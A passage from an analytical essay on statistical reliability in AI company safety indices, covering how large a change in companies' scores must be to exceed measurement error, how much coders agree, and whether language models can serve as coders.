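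Changes in rank are weaker evidence than changes in score, because a company's rank also depends on its competitors' scores. The institute's summary presents Meta's two-place rise and xAI's three-place fall under the heading "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates", and Axios reported both without a margin of error. In December, 0.19 points separated the fourth-ranked company from the eighth. Meta would have come fourth in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the next company, Z.ai, scored 0.88. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell.

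If those five companies had identical true scores in both editions, their order would be random. Each would move by two or more places 48% of the time, and by three or more 24% of the time.

The institute's press release for the July 2025 edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), reported a change of rank in its headline. Google DeepMind's score had risen since the first edition, from 1.55 to 1.76, but OpenAI's had risen more, from 1.32 to 2.10.

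The scores do support a division between the three leading companies and the rest. Third and fourth place were 0.91 points apart in December and 0.69 in July, and both gaps exceed the 0.60 threshold at a reliability of 0.90. The thresholds for change over time also apply to gaps between two companies in the same edition if the errors in their scores are independent, because both kinds of difference contain two errors.

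### False alarms across companies and domains

At the 95% threshold, eight companies whose practices had not changed would produce an average of 0.4 false alarms per edition. If their errors are independent, at least one false alarm would occur in 34% of editions, and two or more in about 6%. So if the scores are reliable enough for both xAI and DeepSeek to pass the threshold, chance is unlikely to explain both changes.

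A stricter test can keep the chance of any false alarm across all eight companies at about 5%. It requires a change of 2.73 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96, which raises the threshold at a reliability of 0.95 from 0.42 to 0.59. The changes for xAI and DeepSeek would then fall below the threshold, and would pass only if the reliability were about 0.96 or higher.

False alarms become more likely when readers look at the six domains separately. The eight companies have 48 domain grades between them, and testing each for change at the 95% level would produce 2.4 false alarms on average if none had really changed. If the errors were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%.

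Readers see only letter grades for the domains. Between December and July, 35 of the 48 grades changed, 14 upwards and 21 downwards. Anthropic's grades rose in four domains and fell in the other two, while its composite score changed by 0.01. Real improvements and declines may have cancelled out, or the domain grades may be noisy. The composite score is consistent with either explanation, so its stability is not good evidence that Anthropic's practices stayed the same.

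Domain scores should contain more error than the composite, which averages six of them. If the six errors are independent and of equal size, each domain score has √6, or about 2.4, times the composite's standard error. At a composite reliability of 0.95, a domain score would then have to change by about 1.0 grade point to exceed plausible error. Both figures would be smaller if reviewers tended to be generous or harsh to a company in every domain. Z.ai had one of the largest domain falls, from D+ to F in Risk Assessment. If the institute rounds domain scores down to letters, as it appears to do, that fall could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.69 points, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether it exceeds plausible error.

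### Missed declines and looser thresholds

The 95% test would also miss many real declines. It would detect a true fall of 0.5 points only 37% of the time at a reliability of 0.90, and 64% of the time at 0.95. For a fall of 0.3, roughly one letter step, the figures are 17% and 29%. Google DeepMind's small observed change, for instance, could hide a moderate decline if its July score was slightly too high.

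The harm from a false alarm or a missed decline depends on how people use the result. A false alarm in a headline can unfairly damage a company's reputation and make later warnings less credible, but one that only leads an analyst to reread the company's policies and the reviewers' comments just wastes some time. A missed decline could leave governments and customers relying on safeguards that the company has weakened. For safety monitoring, missing a decline seems worse than a false alarm, provided someone checks the evidence before announcing a decline. That favours a looser threshold for investigating a company than for reporting that it has declined.

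*Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* (Peipert, Cella and Hays, 2024) suggests three confidence levels for patient questionnaires, 95%, 68% and 50%, and recommends choosing among them based on the questionnaire's reliability and the user's tolerance for chance results. The table shows the three levels applied to the AI Safety Index, assuming a reliability of 0.90.

| Confidence level | Threshold in grade points | Chance of detecting a true fall of 0.5 | Expected false alarms if all eight companies are unchanged |
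|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 37% | 0.4 |
| 68% | 0.30 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 83% | 4.0 |

The 68% level doubles the chance of detecting the fall, but at this reliability readers would learn very little from the results. Two of the actual changes exceed 0.30, fewer than the 2.6 expected from chance alone. Four exceed 0.21, the same number expected from chance. At a reliability of 0.95, the 68% threshold is 0.21 and chance alone would produce 2.6 changes above it, so the four observed are still weak evidence of real change.

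The same difficulty arises in clinical data. *Measuring group‑ and individual‑level change*, a study of lymphoma patients, reports that lowering the confidence level from 95% to 68% raised the share of patients classified as having worse fatigue on one questionnaire from 12.4% to 24.7%. If no patient's condition had changed, the lower level would have added about 13.5 percentage points by chance, so the 12.3-point increase could be due to chance alone.

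The probability that a flagged change is real also depends on how common real change is. Peipert and colleagues cite a simulation by Terluin in which half the cases had truly changed and reliability was 0.90. Changes flagged at the 68% level were real 87% of the time, and those flagged at the 95% level were real 97% of the time. When only a tenth of cases had changed and reliability was 0.70, these figures fell to 48% at the 68% level and 77% at the 95% level. AI companies revise their policies and release models so often that the first scenario is probably closer, but nobody has measured how often their true scores change.

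Peipert and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for interpreting individual cases, because misclassifications tend to balance out only across a group. They advise against using any of the three levels when reliability is around 0.70 and the user has little tolerance for chance results. The AI Safety Index grades individual companies, so its headlines should meet the stricter standard.

### Using several editions

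More data can reduce both kinds of mistake, so the table adds scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the July 2025 edition. Z.ai was then called Zhipu AI.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
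| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The latest falls at xAI and DeepSeek are almost the same size, but the companies' earlier scores differ. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in December and lost 0.55 in July. One unusually generous score in December could explain both changes, but so could a real improvement followed by a real decline. xAI had scored about 1.2 twice in a row before its fall, so an unusually generous December score is a less likely explanation for it.

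Comparing the July 2026 score with the average of the two before it gives a more precise test, because averaging reduces error. The threshold falls from 1.96 × √2 to 1.96 × √1.5 times the standard error of measurement. xAI's latest score is 0.55 below its earlier average, which exceeds the threshold if reliability is at least 0.89. DeepSeek's is 0.23 below, which would require a reliability of 0.98. The comparison assumes that neither company's true score changed between July and December 2025 and that the editions measured the same thing. xAI also did not return the institute's survey in July 2026, which may have lowered its score without any change in its safety practices.

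Meta's score has risen in every edition, by 0.67 points in total. A change of that size exceeds plausible error if the scores' reliability is 0.87 or more. But most of the gain came between the first two editions, when five of the six companies' scores rose and the Future of Life Institute revised its indicators. Since July 2025, Meta has gained only 0.26 points.

Waiting for another edition would also help. If reliability is 0.90 and a company's true score falls by 0.5, comparing the average of the two editions before the fall with the average of the two after it raises the chance of detecting the fall from 37% to 64%. But this delays the result by about half a year, which is a long time if the company has dropped an important safeguard, so using several editions is more useful for confirming a decline than for noticing it.

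### Stating the probability of decline

The institute could avoid a single cut-off by publishing the probability that each company's true score fell. The figures below assume that true changes of every size, up or down, were equally plausible beforehand. The last column uses a fall of 0.3 only as an example of a larger decline.

| Company | Any fall, reliability 0.90 | Any fall, reliability 0.95 | Fall of at least 0.3, reliability 0.95 |
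|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51% | 52% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 54% | 56% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 59% | 63% | 14% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 64% | 70% | 19% |
| Z.ai | 78% | 87% | 39% |
| xAI | 96% | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| Meta | 23% | 15% | 1% |

OpenAI has a downward arrow, but the probability that it declined is only slightly above 50%. Z.ai's change fails the usual test at either reliability, but the company more likely declined than not, which is a good reason for anyone monitoring it to re-examine its evidence. The probability of a larger fall is a better guide to which companies to check first, because the probability of any fall counts trivial declines as much as large ones.

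These probabilities are sensitive to the starting assumption. Suppose instead that real changes between editions are usually small, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a reliability of 0.90, the probability that xAI declined then drops from 96% to 83%, and the probability that DeepSeek declined drops to 84%. An index that published such figures would have to state its assumptions about both reliability and real change. Unlike an arrow, this would let readers who disagreed with the assumptions recalculate the probabilities.

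## How disagreement between coders limits what a score change can show

The thresholds for the AI Safety Index depend on an assumed reliability because nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can see how much its reviewers disagreed. When coders score the same evidence separately and report how often they disagreed, outsiders can directly estimate the measurement error that comes from disagreement. Of the three main indices, only the Foundation Model Transparency Index reports this rate.

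### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of decisions on which two coders gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but two coders who barely read the evidence would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the coders would agree if each had awarded the same number of points at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

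Suppose two coders decide whether a company earns a point on each of 20 indicators. The table shows two invented results.

| | Company with mixed scores | Company with mostly zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders award the point | 8 | 1 |
| Only the first coder awards it | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second coder awards it | 1 | 1 |
| Neither coder awards it | 10 | 17 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50.5% | 82% |
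| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.46 |

For the first company, each coder awards 9 of the 20 points. By chance, both would award a point 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time and both would withhold it 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50.5% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) ÷ 0.495 = 0.80. For the second company, each coder awards only 2 points, so chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. The coders disagreed on two indicators for each company, but for the second company those were two of only three indicators that received a point from either coder.

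The same thing happens with real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three coders classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The coders agreed 90% of the time when looking for commercial issues, which were rare in the texts, but their alpha was only 0.37. When they looked for taxes, they agreed 93% of the time, with an alpha of 0.75. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for three coding decisions. Most of its incidents fell into one category, and it recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate.

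A low kappa does not necessarily make a company's total less precise. The two invented companies have two disagreements each, so their totals are about equally uncertain. The number of disagreements is more useful than kappa for judging a change in a total, just as the standard error of measurement is more useful than reliability.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works from disagreements:

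alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the first company, the observed disagreement is 10%. The two coders together awarded 18 points and withheld 22, so two scores drawn at random from the 40 would differ 2 × 18 × 22 ÷ (40 × 39) = 50.8% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.508 = 0.80. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that alpha can handle more than two coders, missing scores and different kinds of scale. Alpha would therefore suit the AI Safety Index, where some reviewers skip some domains and the grades are ordered letters. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) takes a common rule from Krippendorff, which treats an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. These cut-offs apply to individual codes, and a total of many codes can be much more reliable than any one of them.

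The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores such as company totals. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the companies. In this invented example, two coders each score four companies from 0 to 100:

| Company | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 21 |
| B | 35 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 65 |
| D | 79 | 81 |

The second coder is more generous, with an average of 53 against 47. After allowing for each company's average and each coder's average, every score is still 2 points too high or too low. The eight squared errors add up to 32, and dividing by 3 (the number of these errors that are free to vary) gives a residual variance of 10.7. The coders' two averages have a variance of 18, of which 10.7 ÷ 4 = 2.7 is residual error, leaving 15.3 for differences in strictness. The companies' averages have a variance of 666.7, of which 10.7 ÷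 2 = 5.3 is residual error, leaving 661.3. So:

intraclass correlation = 661.3 ÷ (661.3 + 15.3 + 10.7) = 0.96

A second form of the coefficient ignores differences in strictness and gives 661.3 ÷ (661.3 + 10.7) = 0.98. The two values are close but imply quite different thresholds for change. If the same coder scores both editions and is equally strict each time, the standard error of measurement is √10.7 = 3.3 points and the smallest detectable change is 9.1. If a different coder scores each edition, the standard error is √26 = 5.1 points and the smallest detectable change is 14.1.

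### Splitting the error into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, extends this calculation to several sources of error at once. A scorecard has at least three: the coders, the indicators and the occasions. An occasion here is one complete round of gathering and scoring evidence about practices that have not changed. For a company's average indicator score, the main terms are:

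error variance = (company × coder variance ÷ number of coders) + (company × indicator variance ÷ number of indicators) + (company × occasion variance ÷ number of occasions) + (residual variance ÷ number of separate scores)

The first term is large when coders favour different companies. The second is large when a company happens to do well on the indicators the index chose. This term drops out of a change score if both editions use the same indicators. The third is large when a new search would turn up different evidence about a company. A full analysis also has terms for combinations of these sources, and one for coders' overall strictness if the panel changes.

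Suppose the four variances are 36, 400, 16 and 900 on a scale from 0 to 100, and four coders score 40 indicators on one occasion. The error variance is 9 + 10 + 16 + 5.6 = 40.6, so the standard error is 6.4 points. The largest term, 16, comes from the search, and adding coders does not reduce it. Hiring four more coders would therefore lower the standard error only to 5.8 points. Repeating the whole round, including the search, with four coders would lower it to 5.5.

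Estimating the occasion term requires at least two independent rounds close together in time, so two ordinary editions cannot supply it.

### What 138 disagreements mean in points

In the 2025 Transparency Index, two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them. The agreement rate was 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. The scorers discussed each of the 138 disagreements in 2025 and settled on a score.

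If disagreements are independent, the rise in agreement since 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in the average score does not explain it either, because that would raise the agreement expected by chance only from about 51% to 52%. A plausible cause is that the team rewrote several indicators to name the exact information a company must disclose. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one of their tasks by rewriting the definitions and adding rules for mixed cases, the alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

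Wan and colleagues give no margin of error for companies' totals, but the agreement rates allow an estimate. The 2025 figures work out at 10.6 disagreements per company. Each one puts the two coders' totals one point further apart or closer together. If disagreements are independent and equally likely to go either way, the gap between the two totals has a variance of 10.6. Both coders' errors contribute to the gap, so one coder's total has an error variance of 5.3 and the average of the two has 2.65. The corresponding figure for 2024, with 14.7 disagreements per company, is 3.68. If the published totals are about as accurate as the average of the two coders' totals:

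smallest detectable change from 2024 to 2025 = 1.96 × √(2.65 + 3.68) = 4.9 points

Coder error alone would therefore rarely move a company's total by more than about 5 points. The totals for OpenAI, Meta and Mistral fell by much more, between 14 and 37 points, although the new indicators make the two editions harder to compare.

The estimate depends on how well the discussions worked. If they always reached the right answer, the only remaining errors would be those both coders had made, and the threshold would be about 2 points. If they were no better than picking one coder's answer at random, the threshold would be about 7 points. Disagreements may also come in groups. The 2025 index generally gives credit on indicators such as energy use if a company says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it. Two coders who read that rule differently could disagree on energy, carbon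 and water together. If disagreements came in threes that all went the same way, the threshold would be 8.5 points.

The totals are very reliable, even though individual decisions are less certain. Kappa for the 2025 decisions would be about 0.78 if both coders awarded points as often as the final scores did. But the 13 totals have a standard deviation of 24 points, so an error variance of 2.65 implies a reliability of 0.995. Most of the coders' independent errors cancel over 100 indicators. The 0.995 figure accounts only for errors that come from the coders' judgement.

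Disagreements don't cancel in this way when one coder is consistently stricter. If one coder had been stricter in all 10.6 disagreements per company, the two coders' totals would differ by 10.6 points, and each would be 5.3 points from their average. The table shows the threshold when each edition uses new coders whose strictness varies as much as these gaps imply.

| Share of disagreements in which the same coder is stricter | Smallest detectable change, 2024 to 2025 |
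|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 points |
| 75% | 9.9 points |
| 100% | 17.8 points |

These figures are rough because one pair of coders gives little information about how much strictness varies. Discussion probably brought the final scores closer to a common standard, and Wan and colleagues also changed a few scores to apply the criteria consistently across companies. The agreement rate would be the same in all three rows, so an index should also report which coder gave the higher score in each disagreement.

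### One first scorer at SaferAI

Stelling and colleagues report no agreement rate of this kind for SaferAI's scores, and the procedure they describe doesn't produce one. One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, while another scored risk governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

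A count of the reviewers' objections would probably overstate agreement, because the reviewers could see the first score and the argument for it, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion, particularly when the wording is ambiguous.

If each of the 65 criteria had an independent error of about 10 percentage points and all counted equally, the composite would have a standard error of 10 ÷ √65 = 1.2 points and a smallest detectable change of 3.4 points. A consistently generous first scorer would have a larger effect, because one person scored three of the four dimensions. If that person scored 5 points too high and the reviewers left the scores alone, every composite would be 3.75 points too high. A new first scorer in the next edition could then make all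 twelve companies appear to decline. There is no clear sign that the governance scorer was unusually generous, since the median company scored 20% on governance and between 16% and 21% on the other dimensions.

When a company updated its framework during the assessment, SaferAI re-scored only the affected criteria and then checked the other companies' scores for consistency. This makes smaller changes detectable, because errors on the untouched criteria are the same before and after the update and cancel out. Under the same assumptions as before, re-scoring ten criteria would give a smallest detectable change of 1.3 points instead of 3.4. SaferAI also publishes its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so an outside team could score the same frameworks without looking at SaferAI's scores and calculate the missing agreement statistic.

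### When a reviewer's strictness cancels

The AI Safety Index averages the grades of several reviewers, and not every reviewer grades every domain. Suppose three reviewers grade a company in one domain, and the company's practices don't change between two editions of the index. Reviewer A is generous, B is in the middle and C is strict.

| Reviewer | First edition | Second edition, same reviewers | Second edition, without A |
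|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 (C+) | 2.3 (C+) | – |
| B | 2.0 (C) | 2.0 (C) | 2.0 (C) |
| C | 1.3 (D+) | 1.3 (D+) | 1.3 (D+) |
| Average | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.65 |

C's strictness lowers the average in both editions, so it doesn't affect the change if the same people return. If A moves to another domain, the average in the old domain falls by 0.22 even though nobody has changed their mind. The composite averages six domains, so it falls by 0.04 if A's grades don't alter the average in the new domain. That is more than the 0.03 fall after which OpenAI lost its C+.

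A reviewer's strictness also does not cancel out of a score change if their standards shift between editions. The written grading scales should limit this, but reviewers choose their own indicator weights. A reviewer who emphasised a company's technical safety research in December and its existential safety strategy in July could change its Existential Safety grade without seeing any new evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across the panel.

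How much error remains after averaging depends on whether reviewers are strict in every domain or only in some. Suppose their grades for a company in a domain typically vary by 0.7 points, about two letter steps. If four reviewers grade each of the six domains and all 24 errors are independent, the composite has a standard error of 0.7 ÷ √24 = 0.14 and a smallest detectable change of 0.40. If seven reviewers grade all six domains and each is equally strict in every one, the standard error is 0.7 ÷ √7 = 0.26, and the smallest detectable change would be 0.73 if the next edition used an entirely new panel. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek, of 0.52 and 0.55, exceed 0.40 but not 0.73. The institute could narrow this range by publishing the spread of reviewers' grades for each company and domain, without naming the reviewers.

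### Evidence that coders never see

Two coders who read the same incomplete file can agree on every indicator and both be wrong.

The Transparency Index's parallel searches give some idea of how much a search can miss. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, a human team and an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 4 both looked for information, with the agent running up to ten searches per indicator. The agent found information the team had missed on 8 indicators for Midjourney, 17 for Mistral and 11 to 16 for each of the other four. The team found information the agent had missed on 4 to 16 indicators per company. On average, the two searches differed on 21 indicators per company, about twice as many as the coders later disagreed on.

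The agent mostly added information about how companies' models are used after release, with additions on nearly nine indicators per company. On training data, computing power and other resources, it added information on only one indicator for every two companies, and the team found more. Wan and colleagues suggest that finding information about resources usually requires reading a few long documents closely, whereas information about use is scattered over many pages. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the team checked everything the agent found.

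Extra information may not meet the criterion for a point. If a quarter of the agent's additions earned one, a search by people alone would have lowered these companies' scores by about 3 points each. Missing evidence can lower a score but hardly ever raise it, so these errors do not cancel out over many indicators. The team combined the results of both searches, which makes the 2025 scores more complete, though what both searches missed remains unknown. If the search for a later edition were less thorough, the companies would appear to have become less open.

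The other two indices face this problem to different degrees. SaferAI scores only the frameworks, a little over 100 pages in total, so its coders have little text to search. The AI Safety Index covers much more material, and its reviewers all read grading sheets compiled by the institute's staff. Even if they all gave the same grades, that would not show that the staff had found all the important evidence.

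### What companies add when they respond

Before finalising the 2025 scores, the Transparency Index team sent each company its initial scores and the reasons for them. Companies had a week to give a first response, and many continued the discussion by email or in meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

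The average increase of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. Scores are whole numbers, and no whole-number total divided among 13 companies gives 9.71 (126 points gives 9.69 and 127 gives 9.77), but 68 points divided among seven companies does. Companies that did not take part in the response phase may have gained little or nothing.

An increase of nearly 10 points is about twice the threshold for coder error, so its cause matters. Some of it may come from a company correcting measurement error, by pointing out a public document that the scorers overlooked or explaining an answer they misread. Some may also come from the company releasing information for the first time because it has seen which points it is missing. This is a real improvement in transparency, even if the index prompted it.

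Wan and colleagues do not separate points gained through new disclosure from points gained for information that was already public, but there are reasons to think that new disclosure accounts for a substantial part of the gains. Companies that wrote their own reports had at least four weeks to include anything already public, so the scorers should have overlooked fewer existing documents. Companies had also disclosed new information for the previous index. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), that year's company reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. However, the 2025 indicators demanded specific details, and a company could have gained points by restating public facts more precisely. Settling the question would require checking whether each fact was already public when the company received its initial scores.

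The corrections probably favour the companies, whatever the split, because a company has good reason to dispute a point it was wrongly denied but no reason to dispute one it was wrongly given. If the company responds just as fully in every edition, this bias stays about the same and has little effect on the change in its score. But if it gains 10 points by responding one year and ignores the scorers the next, its total could fall by 10 even if what it was willing to publish on its own had not changed.

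### Language models as coders

Language models could make repeated scoring much cheaper. The Transparency Index used its agent only to find evidence, and people decided all the published scores. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated pipeline in which several language models score the documentation of AI models by consensus. Such scores could replace human ones if the models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

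In yes-or-no classification, recent models mostly agree with human coders about as well as the humans agree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same instructions as their three human coders. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average was 0.28, and the same 12 models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with one another about the same texts as the humans did. An index's staff could therefore run several models on a draft indicator to find ambiguous wording before human coders begin. The human coders in this study were the paper's three authors, who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so an experienced scoring team would be harder to match.

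Results for policies and regulation are more mixed. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) had language models classify 3,726 passages from privacy policies and found a kappa of 0.63 with the majority view of three law students. The students' agreement with one another averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 by category. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) tested models on a narrower task, sorting benchmark questions into the risk categories of the European Union's code of practice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with kappas of 0.75 for dangerous capabilities and 0.82 for harmful tendencies.

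Models did much worse when they had to give a graded score. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), which compared AI safety documents topic by topic, the models' scores differed from human scores by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points on a five-point scale, while the human scorers mostly agreed with one another. The study suggests that the models lacked worked examples and a detailed scoring guide, which an index could supply. Trained people also find some judgements difficult. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts assessed each document for compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and their agreement was only moderate, too low for strong conclusions.

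These findings suggest that models are better suited to the Transparency Index's one-point indicators than to the AI Safety Index's broad letter grades. Several of the studies used models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. In the privacy study, three models had a kappa of 0.86 with one another, compared with 0.63 between models and people. The study attributes the higher figure to clear instructions and an easy task, and warns against treating it like agreement among experts. Models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, and averaging more models would not remove them.

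One advantage of a model over a human panel for measuring change is that an index could score the evidence from both editions with the same version of the model and the same instructions. If the model scores an indicator too low, it will probably do so by about the same amount both times, and most of that error will cancel. A model with openly released weights would suit this best, because the index could keep its own copy after the developer moved to a newer version. In the tests by Nakamura and colleagues, open models did about as well as the leading commercial ones.

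## Few indicators, and scores stuck near the bottom or top of the scale

In the Transparency Index, most of the coders' independent errors cancel across its 100 indicators. The AI Safety Index has only 37 indicators, and three of its six domains have just four each, so errors have less chance to cancel. Some of its scores are also so low that they could hardly fall further, even if the company's practices got worse.

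### The Spearman-Brown formula

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for how reliability depends on the length of a test. It assumes that all the items measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are independent. If a test becomes k times as long, the standard deviation of its true scores grows k times. The errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only √k times. The reliability of the new test is therefore:

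new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If a publisher cuts a scorecard with a reliability of 0.95 from 40 indicators to four, k is 0.1 and the new reliability is 0.095 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.095 ÷ 0.145 = 0.66. The table also shows how the smallest detectable change varies, assuming that the composite is an average from 0 to 100 and companies' true scores have a standard deviation of 20.

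| Indicators | Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 14.5 | 40.2 |

Halving the number of indicators from 40 to 20 barely affects reliability, but it raises the smallest detectable change by 41%. With four indicators, a company's score would have to change by two-fifths of the scale for the change to count as reliable.

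A shortened questionnaire can be more reliable than the formula predicts because researchers choose which items to keep. *Replicating and extending the reliability, criterion validity, and treatment sensitivity* compares a 30-item rating scale for psychotic symptoms with a ten-item version. The full scale had a reliability of 0.90. From that, the formula predicts 0.75 for ten items, but the short version reached 0.84. Even so, the smallest detectable change was 43% larger with the short version, at 0.67 instead of 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 7.

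The formula also works for coders, if their errors are independent. In the study of mental health responses, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.27, so the formula predicts 0.53 for the average of three experts and 0.72 for the average of seven.

### What short tests miss

Clinicians like short questionnaires because they save patients' time. *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2014) examined tests of at most about 15 items and found in simulations that shorter tests carry a higher risk of wrong conclusions about whether a client has changed.

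*Future of Psychometrics* (Sijtsma, 2012) reports related simulations by Sijtsma and Wilco Emons. They used the reliable change index to test for improvement only, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The index detected an improvement of half a standard deviation 39% of the time with five items and 58% of the time with ten. It detected an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation 19% of the time with five items and 37% of the time with 20. It detected improvements of a full standard deviation or more over 70% of the time at every test length. Sijtsma and Emons concluded that a test needs more than ten items to detect a medium-sized change.

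These detection rates may be too optimistic for a scorecard. Sijtsma lists alphas of 0.70 for the five-item test and 0.81 for the ten-item test. With those values, the standard formula gives detection rates of about 16% and 20% for the half-standard-deviation improvement. The rates may differ because the simulations defined the size of a change differently. On the AI Safety Index, half a standard deviation was 0.34 grade points in December, or about one letter step.

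Reliability coefficients can make short tests look better than they are. In Sijtsma's example, cutting a questionnaire from 20 items to five lowers alpha from 0.90 to 0.70, which many researchers would still accept for such a short test, but it doubles the 90% interval around a person's score from 13% of the scale's length to 26%. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma (2013), in *Shortening the S-STAI*, compared a 20-item anxiety scale with twelve shortened versions, using real data from 377 patients and 375 of their relatives. They found that shortening had a small effect on reliability but a large one on precision. They considered the short versions acceptable for research but potentially problematic for decisions about individual patients.

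Letter grades sort companies into categories, which short tests also do poorly. *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) calls a classification consistent if repeated testing would put the person on the correct side of a cut-off nearly every time, such as in 90% of repetitions. Tests of up to 15 items classified at most half of a group consistently, while tests of 20 or 40 items did much better.

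Sijtsma describes another simulation, which resembles the AI Safety Index because it adds up several subtests. An employer selects the top quarter of applicants by their total score on five subtests. With five items in each subtest, only 41% of the applicants who truly belonged in the top quarter would be selected in at least 90% of repetitions. With 40 items in each, 78% would be.

### How much one indicator counts in the AI Safety Index

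If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each indicator would make up 1/24 of the composite in a domain with four indicators and 1/60 in Information Sharing. A company that went from an F to an A on one indicator would then raise its composite by 0.17 points in a four-indicator domain and by 0.07 in Information Sharing.

Even weights would have some odd results. Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing, so they would carry one-eighth of the composite, while the four public safety benchmarks in Current Harms would carry only about 7%. One of the Information Sharing indicators is whether a company returned the institute's survey. xAI did not return it in July, but that indicator alone could account for at most 0.07 of the 0.52 points xAI lost. The indirect effect could be larger, because survey answers also provide evidence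 on whistleblowing policies and external testing.

Small domains are also less precise. Suppose each indicator has an independent error of one grade point in every edition:

| Indicators in the domain | Standard error of the domain score | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.9 |

Under this assumption, the three small domains contain 12 of the 37 indicators but produce two-thirds of the error variance in the composite. The composite's standard error is 0.18, only slightly higher than the 0.16 it would be if all 37 indicators had equal weight.

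Weighting domains equally is easy to defend. Weighting indicators equally instead would give Information Sharing 27% of the composite and Existential Safety 11%, and few people who worry about catastrophic risks would accept that for slightly less error. Adding indicators to the small domains would make their scores more precise without changing how much each domain counts.

More indicators would help less if their errors were correlated. All four indicators in Safety Frameworks concern the same published document, so a reviewer who misunderstood it could misjudge all of them. If errors within each domain were identical, ten indicators would be no better than one, and the composite's standard error would be 0.41. Reviewers also give one grade for the whole domain, and adding indicators would not correct a reviewer who is too generous to a company. Only adding reviewers can reduce that error.

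### Are the indicators a sample?

A company might have scored better or worse if the index had used different indicators. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of indicators is a source of measurement error.

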